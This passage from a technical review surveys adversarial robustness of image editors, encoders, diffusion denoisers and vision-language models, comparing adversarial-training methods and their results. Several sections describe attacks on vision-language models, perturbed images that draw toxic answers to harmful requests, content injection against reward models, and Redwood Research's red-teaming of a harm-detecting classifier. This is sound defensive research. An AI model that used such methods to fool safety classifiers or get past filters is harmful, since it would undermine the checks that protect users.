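The PSNR gain calls for caution because, in the last row of the table, removing the originality loss gives the highest PSNR but clearly the worst LPIPS and FID. Blur produces this pattern, because a smooth average of the possible textures is often closer to the true pixels than a sharp guess. The original autoencoder was trained with a discriminator, which rewards sharp texture, and SRL-VAE's loss leaves it out. Some of the PSNR gain may therefore come from the change of loss rather than from the perturbations. Training the encoder for the same 5,000 steps on clean photos would separate the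 two effects. However, SRL-VAE also improved FID, which blur alone wouldn't have done, so it seems to do no serious harm to clean photos.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder may also be an easy case, because it already alters clean photos more than a perturbation of 8/255 does. An encoder that discards faint detail to resist such perturbations loses little that this autoencoder would have preserved. FLUX.1's autoencoder preserves more detail, so it would probably lose more from the same training.

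Lee and colleagues also trained a small DiT image generator from scratch on each encoder's codes. Its FID was 91.5 with the original encoder and 91.3 with SRL-VAE. Both versions still generated poor images after only ten passes over ImageNet, so the test could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

Changing the weight α of the originality loss reveals the trade-off. This table shows how well each encoder rebuilds photos protected with PhotoGuard.

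| Encoder | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.67 | 0.669 | 109.5 |
| SRL-VAE, α = 0.1 | 21.79 | 0.552 | 75.9 |
| SRL-VAE, α = 0.01 | 27.23 | 0.324 | 28.5 |
| SRL-VAE, α = 0.001 | 28.38 | 0.306 | 19.9 |

The encoder resists PhotoGuard better when training puts less weight, α, on matching the original codes. At α = 0.1, most of the damage remains. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 to preserve quality on clean photos, although 0.001 was more robust. They report no clean scores for 0.1 or 0.001, but removing the matching term entirely nearly doubles the FID on clean photos, from 7.9 to 15.5. SRL-VAE therefore achieves a favourable balance between robustness and clean image quality, but the trade-off remains.

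### When the attacker knows the new encoder

Lee and colleagues tested both encoders on the same protected photos and don't report recomputing the attack against the adversarially trained one. Their results therefore show that old perturbations transfer poorly to the new encoder, but not how well it resists perturbations made for it.

A photo that is already online keeps its old perturbation, so a stranger who installs the new encoder once can edit all such photos more successfully. Owners can protect future photos against both encoders by combining the encoders' gradients, but only if the new encoder is available.

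A developer can conclude much less, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 resisted perturbations made using version 2.1 but not those made using version 1.5 itself. The adversarially trained StarGAN also still produced mostly disrupted outputs under a recomputed PGD attack.

Lee and colleagues also examined the codes directly. The new encoder's codes change more smoothly than the original encoder's as the photo changes along two random directions, and they stay closer together when the photo has Gaussian noise. An attack searches for the worst direction among hundreds of thousands, so smoothness along two random ones is weak evidence of robustness to attack. The new encoder's codes for photos protected with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze also look smoother and more orderly than the original's, but Lee and colleagues don't report recomputing these perturbations for the new encoder either.

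Random noise may even be enough to neutralise old perturbations. Zhao and colleagues retrained an encoder Ẽ without any attack, by minimising

(1/d) · ‖ Ẽ(x + η) − E(x) ‖²

where η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, E is the original encoder and d is the size of the code. They use it to check whether a protection depends on the exact encoder that it was computed on. It would make a good control for SRL-VAE. If this encoder coped with PhotoGuard equally well, the search for worst-case perturbations would have added nothing in that test.

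Someone can also adapt the whole editor to one protected photo. *VOID* (2026) presents a protection that inflates the variance of the photo's code. It tested this kind of adaptation by fine-tuning the encoder, decoder and denoiser together until they could rebuild the protected photo through 15 denoising steps. This took about 79 GB of memory, and the edits stayed severely blurred. The test does not show how *VOID*'s perturbations would fare against SRL-VAE, because the fine-tuning used one fixed perturbation and no attack.

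### Encoders that faced recomputed attacks

Better tests exist for a related type of encoder. A discrete image tokenizer replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that a language model can process a picture as a sequence of symbols. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, trained such encoders with

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖ hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀) ‖²

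where hᵢ is the i-th part of the code before the replacement, θ the new weights and θ₀ the original ones. This single term pulls the code of the perturbed photo towards the old code of the clean photo, and so covers both robustness and compatibility. SRL-VAE needs separate terms for the two.

Training consisted of one pass over ImageNet with fresh ten-step attacks. For the test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack through the entire defended system, using a substitute gradient for the replacement step because that step has no useful gradient. The table gives the average accuracy of UniTok, one of these tokenizers, on three classification datasets.

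| Budget in training | Clean photos | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Adversarial training can make an encoder more robust, even against an informed attacker. Training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean photos by about six points and raises accuracy under the stronger attack from zero to 50%. The model trained at 16/255 does worse than the one trained at 12/255 in every column of the table.

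The protection also carries over to a larger model that wasn't retrained, a language model that answers questions about pictures and uses UniTok as its image encoder. With the tokenizer trained at 8/255, the language model's average accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 6.4% to 39.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. This is encouraging for SRL-VAE, which also hardens only the encoder. But answering a question requires far less detail than editing a photo, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't test editing.

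Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, had less success. They fine-tuned the encoders of four tokenizers and scored the resulting diagnoses by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of sick and healthy patients and 0.5 for guessing. Against the attack type used in training, AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.92. When the attacker switched to a loss computed through the decoder and the diagnostic classifier, AUC fell to about zero for three of the four tokenizers.

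This failure has more than one possible cause. Loughzali and colleagues trained on only 128 images per dataset, with perturbations computed in advance, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used all of ImageNet and recomputed the attack at every step. The diagnostic classifier was also fragile. Attacking it directly, without a tokenizer, drove AUC to zero at every budget, so the decoded pictures may have looked fine and still been misclassified.

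Another of their results points to a possible gap in SRL-VAE's training. For MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, one attack lowered the AUC of a classifier that uses the code from 0.919 to 0.239, while a classifier that uses the decoded picture still reached 0.923. A perturbation can therefore badly damage the code while leaving the decoded picture usable. SRL-VAE's training attack targets only the decoded picture, but an editor's denoiser works on the code. A proper test of SRL-VAE would recompute both an attack on the distance between codes and one that runs through the denoiser.

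### Why a denoiser's prediction has to change

For an encoder, the goal under perturbation is simple, because the code should stay where it was. The same demand on a denoiser is a mistake, and a little algebra shows why. Adding a perturbation δ to the noisy code z_t = a·z₀ + b·n gives

z_t + δ = a·z₀ + b·(n + δ/b)

The perturbed code thus contains the noise n + δ/b. Suppose the denoiser still predicts n. The estimate of the finished code is then

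ẑ₀ = (z_t + δ − b·n) / a = z₀ + δ/a

so the perturbation stays in the picture and even grows, because a is less than 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a perturbation of 0.03 becomes an error of 0.05. If the denoiser instead raises its prediction by δ/b, here 0.0375, the error disappears.

A function is invariant if its output stays the same when its input changes, and equivariant if its output changes with the input in a fixed way. A classifier should be invariant to small perturbations, but a denoiser should be equivariant to perturbations of its noisy input, because it has to predict the extra noise in order to remove it.

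Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, build this into the training loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ‖ n̂(z_t + δ, t) − n − δ/b ‖² ]

Wang and colleagues set out to fix a weakness of diffusion models that is unrelated to attackers. The denoiser is trained on real pictures with noise added, but during generation it works from its own earlier output, and its errors accumulate from step to step. They show that guarding against this mismatch amounts to training with small shifts of the input. They replace the unknown shifts with the worst ones in a small range, and adjust the noise the denoiser must predict to match each shift.

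Wang and colleagues take three or five attack steps per batch and update the model after each one, using the same backward pass for the attack and the update. Ordinary adversarial training finishes the attack before it updates the model. Their method trained 2.6 times as fast as adversarial training with PGD and gave similar or better images.

### Small perturbations can improve quality

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model that generates 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures. With a fast sampler and five denoising steps, FID fell from 27.7 to 17.4. With the DDIM sampler and 50 steps, it fell from 5.65 to 4.67, compared with 5.48 after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained a fast text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With eight steps, its FID was 10.7 instead of 12.6, and its outputs matched the prompts about equally well.

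An older method, ADM-IP, adds random noise to the input and leaves the target fixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photos, it worsened FID from 34.3 to 43.2 with five DDIM steps, while the adversarial method improved it to 26.4. With 50 steps of a third sampler, however, ADM-IP improved FID from 4.55 to 3.42, close to the adversarial method's 3.34. A fixed target evidently does not always hurt image quality when the added noise is small and random.

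So adversarial training doesn't have to make a diffusion model's pictures worse. But these experiments measure picture quality without an attacker, and the robustness in the paper's title is mainly robustness to the model's own errors.

### Large perturbations cost detail

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, use a similar idea with much larger perturbations and do test attacks. Their loss, with δ measured in units of the noise, is

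‖ n̂(z_t, t) − n ‖² + λ_t · ‖ n̂(z_t + b·δ, t) − n̂(z_t, t) − δ ‖²

The left term is the ordinary training loss. The right term trains the model to shift its prediction by exactly δ when the noise shifts by δ. A single FGSM step from a random start finds δ, within a limit that shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as usual. When Briglia and colleagues left out the last δ, which trains the model for invariance instead, FID on CIFAR-10 was 356.9, compared with 7.2 for an ordinary model.

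Briglia and colleagues' models generate images from pure noise and work directly on pixels. They trained one set of models on clean images. For two other sets, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to 90% of the training images, but still calculated FID against clean images.

| Dataset | Training pictures | FID, ordinary training | FID, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
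| CIFAR-10 | clean | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA faces | clean | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| CelebA faces | noise 0.1 | 54.9 | 14.5 |
| CelebA faces | noise 0.2 | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN bedrooms | clean | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| LSUN bedrooms | noise 0.1 | 53.8 | 44.1 |
| LSUN bedrooms | noise 0.2 | 95.9 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training helps a great deal when the training images are noisy. An ordinary model learns to reproduce the noise, while an adversarially trained one mostly leaves it out. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.1, training with random perturbations instead gave an FID of 79.2, worse than ordinary training.

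On clean pictures, adversarial training makes image quality much worse. FID increases fourfold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold on the other two datasets, though Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight. The generated pictures look smooth and lose background detail because the loss trains the denoiser to treat small deviations as noise, and fine texture consists of small deviations.

Perturbation size probably explains much of the contrast with Wang and colleagues, whose images improved. At the noisiest steps, Briglia and colleagues let each value change by about one standard deviation of the noise, whereas the settings Wang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 allow an average change of at most about 0.045 per value. Wang and colleagues also started from a pretrained model in their main experiments, while Briglia and colleagues mostly trained from scratch.

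### Attacks on the generation process

Briglia and colleagues attacked their models by perturbing the unfinished image during generation, at a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 1,000 steps. They recomputed the attack for each model. The strongest version uses PGD and averages the gradient over five random noise samples, as in expectation over transformation (EoT). The table gives FID.

| Steps attacked | Ordinary, FGSM | Adversarially trained, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD with EoT | Adversarially trained, PGD with EoT |
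|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 19.3 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 52.0 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 90.7 | 196.0 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The adversarially trained model is more robust. Attacking half of its steps does about as much damage as attacking a quarter of the ordinary model's steps. Both models fail when the attack covers every step.

PGD, the repeated attack, does hardly more damage than the single-step attack, possibly more because of how PGD was set up than because the models are robust. Each of its 20 steps is one-twentieth of the maximum perturbation, so a value reaches the limit only if all 20 steps move it in the same direction, which leaves no steps for corrections. Larger steps could do more damage.

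FID is also an awkward measure here. If these are the CIFAR-10 models trained on clean pictures, as seems likely, attacking a quarter of the adversarially trained model's steps with FGSM improves its FID from 28.7 to 19.3. The attack may be adding back some of the texture that the training removed.

### From generators to editors

The denoiser experiments don't test photo editing or inpainting. Their attacker changes the partly denoised image inside the model, which the owner of a photo can't do. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains a denoiser adversarially, but uses it to clean images for a classifier. These results are only indirect evidence of whether such training would protect an editor, which depends on how the photo enters the model.

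The simplest editors add noise to the photo's latent and denoise the result. A perturbation that shifts the latent by Δ shifts the noisy latent by a·Δ, where a is the factor by which the noising step scales the latent. An equivariant denoiser should predict this shift as extra noise and remove it, so adversarial training might well help. It could still fail if the encoder enlarges the perturbation beyond the sizes used in training. The denoiser also has no sure way to distinguish a perturbation from small real details, such as freckles.

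Diffusion inpainters, InstructPix2Pix and FLUX.1 Kontext receive the photo as a separate input. A perturbation there leaves the noise in z_t unchanged, so the correct prediction is still n. For this input, a fixed target is right:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ n̂(z_t, t, E(x + δ), c) − n ‖² ]

Here x is the source photo, c is the instruction or mask, and z_t is a noisy version of the correct edited picture. Training on a moving target doesn't make the model robust to changes in x, so the methods of Wang and Briglia wouldn't carry over to these editors unchanged. No published study appears to have trained an editor with the loss above. With a large perturbation budget, such training would presumably also make the model rely less on the photo, as adversarial training does with the linear inpainter, so edits would preserve the person or scene less faithfully.

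Hardening the encoder avoids the choice between the two losses. If the encoder returned nearly the same code for a photo under every permitted perturbation, the denoiser would receive nearly the same input, regardless of how the editor feeds it the code. That wouldn't be enough for Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, which also pass the photo to a vision-language model. So far, SRL-VAE's editing results cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and mask-free edits of whole photos.

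Adversarially training the denoiser of a current editor would take a lot of compute, but fine-tuning could reduce the amount. On CelebA with a noise level of 0.1, Briglia and colleagues used the adversarial loss only for the last 100 passes over the data. This gave an FID of 23.3, compared with 65.4 for the ordinary model and 14.5 for adversarial training from the start.

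## Do these findings hold for generative systems in general?

Three patterns in the evidence on image editors might apply more widely: learning to generate pictures doesn't make a model robust, the encoder is often the weakest part, and adversarial training reduces failures without removing them. Research on image classifiers, vision-language models and text filters allows a rough check of each, although most of these studies evaluate labels or answers instead of generated pictures.

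### Does learning to generate data bring robustness?

Researchers once had good reason to hope that generative classifiers would resist adversarial attacks. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an image x given a label y, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label. Because it has to account for every pixel, while an ordinary classifier can ignore most of them, it should be harder to fool. It should also be able to detect attacks, because a perturbed image should have a low probability.

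Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even a nearly perfect model offers no such guarantee. In their counterexample, almost all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, and a small share lies in the ball inside it. Class B lies mostly far away, with a much smaller share in the same ball. The model's only mistake is to spread class A evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions this mistake is tiny, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has less than 0.01% of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1.

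The model therefore puts so little of class A in the inner ball that it labels every point there as class B. An attacker can take almost any point of class A, move it inwards by at most Δ and get a confident wrong label. This works for about half of all the data. The model also gives the moved point a higher probability than the original, so a check for improbable inputs doesn't catch it.

Fetaya and colleagues got opposite results on two datasets when they attacked flow models, which are generative networks that compute exact probabilities. They trained the models on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10). One attack starts from a real picture of another class and moves it towards the original, while the model still gives it the wrong label and a normal probability. This attack never succeeded on the digits and always succeeded on the photos, although it could change a photo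 by a Euclidean distance of only 0.13, compared with 1.5 for a digit.

Blends of two real pictures from different classes showed why. Every blend counted as a normal input in only 0.5% of the digit pairs, but in all of the photo pairs. On average, the model assigned the photo blends slightly higher probabilities than real photos. Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to the training goal. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a photo carries thousands, so a model trained to assign high probabilities gains little from getting the label right.

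Much of the robustness that made diffusion models look more promising came from random noise that weakened the attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that estimates of their robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that still get the right label, fell from about 46% in one re-evaluation to 16.8% in a later one that controlled the randomness.

The same thing happened to classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) argued that such features can give good robustness without adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested one configuration and found that its robust accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3% when the attack averaged its gradient over the noise.

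Learning to remove noise brings some robustness. With the noise fixed, Huang and colleagues found that diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than those of an ordinary classifier. Using these features as an extra training signal for an adversarially trained classifier raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 63.4% to 64.1%, and its accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 92.3%. Features from a classifier trained on equally noisy images reduced robustness, so the benefit seems to come from the denoising task and not from the noise alone.

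### Is the encoder usually the weak point?

Vision-language models are the closest comparison to latent diffusion editors because most of them also first pass the image through an encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, takes its encoder from CLIP. A small projection layer converts the encoder's output into input for a language model, which writes the answer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) points out that developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest, which can leave the encoder without any defence.

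Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around different encoders and attacked each complete model at 8/255. The attack used several reference answers for each picture, then was repeated on the pictures where the first round had failed. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100.

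| Encoder | Rest of the model trained on attacks? | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | no | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | no | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
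| AdvXLCLIP-L | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With ordinary CLIP, the attack destroys nearly all of the model's ability to describe pictures. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder but was trained at very large scale on perturbed pictures and their captions. Replacing CLIP with it restores more than 40% of the clean captioning score under attack, even though the language model was never trained on attacks. A robust encoder also helped OpenFlamingo, which combines the same CLIP encoder with a different language model.

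FARE is a CLIP encoder fine-tuned so that its output for a perturbed picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. SRL-VAE, the hardened Stable Diffusion encoder, similarly has to stay compatible with its original. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust an encoder can become. Their comparison doesn't isolate the requirement's effect, because AdvXLCLIP-L, which didn't have to match CLIP, also trained on far more data than FARE. The ViT-B/16 encoder didn't have to match CLIP either, and it did worse than FARE.

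Attacks that use only the encoder support the same conclusion. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports strong attacks on several open models from perturbations computed on the vision encoder alone. Encoder attacks transfer less reliably to models whose encoder is unknown. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), earlier ones often fail because they place too much of the perturbation on the background and too little on the parts of the image that the answer depends on. Its own attack concentrates on those parts and transfers better to both open and commercial models.

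*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) concludes that robustness isn't primarily a property of the encoder. The study attacked 200 photos and followed the disturbance through every layer with the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate states into words. The language model amplified the corrupted signal for some photos, but for others it suppressed the signal and still answered correctly.

The two findings are compatible if the encoder determines how much of the disturbance reaches the language model, which then determines whether the answer changes. Malik and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about what a developer should change first, because they replaced the encoder and measured the result. But they also retrained the language model around each new encoder, so part of the gain could come from the retraining. DiE-VL, which spoils edits through a vision-language model, also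 targets layers beyond the image encoder.

The image encoder is a common weak point in systems that take pictures as input, but not the only one. This finding can't extend to every generative system, because some vision-language models have no separate encoder and text-only models don't process images.

### Does adversarial training leave failures behind?

Malik and colleagues' table shows that adversarial training can do harm. When they trained LLaVA on attacked images but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, the captioning score fell by almost half on clean images and from 1.1 to zero on attacked ones. With the robust encoder, the same training helped a little. It worked best when the encoder stayed frozen, since training the encoder on attacks as well lowered the captioning score on attacked images from 43.5 to 35.1.

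The benefit extended beyond the training attack. Training used three-step attacks with perturbations of 4/255, but the model's robustness also improved at 8/255, and it resisted attacks that used other losses. Both models with the robust encoder produced much less toxic text when perturbed images accompanied harmful requests, although neither had been trained on such attacks. In all of these tests, however, the attacker made a small change to every pixel.

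Text has no such limit on the size of a change. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which anyone got hurt. A language model wrote the continuations, each one sentence long. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, helped by a tool that suggested replacement words, and the researchers added these examples to the training data.

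After this training, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a miss, up from 13. Later versions of the classifier caught most of the examples aimed at earlier ones, but people could still find new examples that fooled them. On ordinary story continuations, the estimated rate of missed injuries went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference too small to be sure of. Redwood later judged that its first account of these results was too positive. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and trained on about 4,900 examples from tool-assisted attacks, so a larger model with more data might have improved more.

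*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) varied the kind of attack used to train language models that score texts, including reward models, which rate another model's answers. Training on word swaps made the models harder to fool with word swaps, and stronger training helped more. But neither word-swap training nor PGD training reliably helped against content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra material into the text.

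Training on injections gave the best protection against injections but usually protected less well against word swaps, except in reward models, where it protected against swaps even better than PGD training did. Developers therefore can't assume that robustness to one type of change implies robustness to another. The same is true of image editors, which researchers have tested mostly with small changes to pixel values.

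### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why adversarial examples have been so hard to eliminate. For each class c, they define a network's perceptual manifold as the set of all pictures that it confidently assigns to that class:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

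where D is the number of pixel values. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in c, until it passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy from the variances λ along the samples' principal directions:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The result is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in every direction.

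On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier's set of images for one class had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photos of that class had about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, estimated at least 500 dimensions for the classifier's set and about 20 for the photos. On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photos. CLIP's set of images for "a photo of a bedroom" was as large as its set for a string of random letters.

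Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially more pictures as cats than a person would. If the cat set fills almost the whole space, a photo of a truck can't be far from it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise in a toy model where the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture is about

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

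where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In their example with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

In tests on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random pictures lay further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions per class. Most samples looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses for its classes with the fewest dimensions.

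This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, since nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. The two measurements also overlap. If random noise needs hardly any change before a network confidently classifies it as a cat, the samples stay close to the noise they started from, which varies in every direction, so the estimated dimension is automatically high.

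The argument doesn't directly reach models that output pictures. Salvatore and colleagues tested only classifiers and CLIP, and they suggest language as an extension. For an editor f with condition c and seed s, the nearest equivalent would be the set of photos that it turns into something close to a target picture t:

{ x : d( f(x, c, s), t ) ≤ τ }

where d is now a distance between pictures and τ a tolerance. If this set came close to every photo, an attacker could steer almost any edit towards t with a small perturbation. No published study appears to have measured it. An untargeted attack doesn't need such a set at all, because it only has to move the output away from the normal edit.

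A high dimension also wouldn't prove that such a model is fragile. An encoder that replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average colour is very stable, because a perturbation of 8/255 can't change any average by more than 8/255. But averaging discards 63 of every 64 values, so the photos that share a code form a set with about 98% of all dimensions. To give one photo the code of another, an attacker would normally have to change the colours of whole blocks visibly. For editors, the distance to the set therefore matters more than its dimension. The original argument applies more directly to vision-language models such as LLaVA, which get their information about a picture from CLIP.

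### Why can a robust classifier inpaint?

Adversarial training can give a classifier an ability that it never trained for. As mentioned earlier, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* fills holes with nothing but a classifier and PGD. For a photo x with label y and mask M, it solves

minimise over x′ of L(x′, y) + λ · ‖ (x′ − x) ⊙ M ‖₂

where L is the classifier's loss and the right term penalises changes to the visible pixels. The classifier can usually predict the label from the damaged photo.

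With an ordinary classifier, the same optimisation would mostly add faint noise, because that is enough to raise the classifier's confidence. Adversarial training stops small changes from affecting the prediction, so the gradient favours larger changes to features such as an animal's stripes or the shape of its head. The fill tends to look plausible even when it differs from the original photo.

The same method can generate whole pictures, but their scores need careful interpretation. On ImageNet, the pictures reached an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. By FID, BigGAN was far better, at 7.4 against 36.0. According to the paper, the Inception Score is high because the generated pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of the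 classifier used to compute it.

Two other studies explain the link between robustness and generation through energy-based models. On this view, adversarial training partly trains a generative model. An energy-based model assigns low energy to probable pictures and high energy to improbable ones. Training it involves changing pictures to lower their energy, then adjusting the model to raise the energy of the resulting pictures and lower that of real photos. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) argues that PGD similarly draws samples from the model during adversarial training, though in a biased way. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) treats a robust classifier as an energy-based model and compares the energy around real photos after ordinary and adversarial training.

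Recognisable features are a common result of robustness but poor evidence for it. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* cites a study in which training against a weak attacker gave a classifier recognisable gradients but little or no robustness. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also obtains varied pictures by optimising against models trained only to recognise images, so adversarial training may not be the only way to get pictures from a classifier. An adversarially trained inpainter might likewise respond mainly to changes that people can see, but that remains a guess until someone trains one.

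### Reasons for and against generalising

The findings are most likely to generalise to systems that take images as input. In all of these systems, attackers can make small changes to many continuous values and use the same gradient methods to choose them. Many of the systems also share an encoder, so a weakness in CLIP can affect models from several developers, much as a weakness in Stable Diffusion's encoder affects several versions of the editor.

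Text differs from images because it is discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel value by one level but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, and a single new word may change the meaning for a human reader too. For this reason, Malik and colleagues consider images far more susceptible to manipulation than text. But text can still be attacked. Salvatore and colleagues expect that exponentially many nonsense sequences lead a language model to any given next word, and note that attackers can use them. Because a perturbation budget such as 8/255 has no direct counterpart in text, damage curves for image editors can't be used to predict how a language model will behave.

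Failures are also harder to count when outputs are open-ended. The vision-language tests mostly used captions and questions with reference answers, and Redwood Research reduced story writing to a yes-or-no question about injuries. A free-form story or an edited photo can change completely and still be what the user wanted. Results on tasks with known answers may therefore be weak evidence of how often an attack ruins open-ended work.

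The evidence is also limited because most of it comes from open or purpose-built models, many of them small or several years old, and most of the image attacks kept pixel changes within a fixed limit. People who misuse a commercial system usually don't have its weights, but they don't have to keep their changes small. They can write instructions into a picture, paste in an object or rephrase a request, and robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't show that a model would resist any of these.
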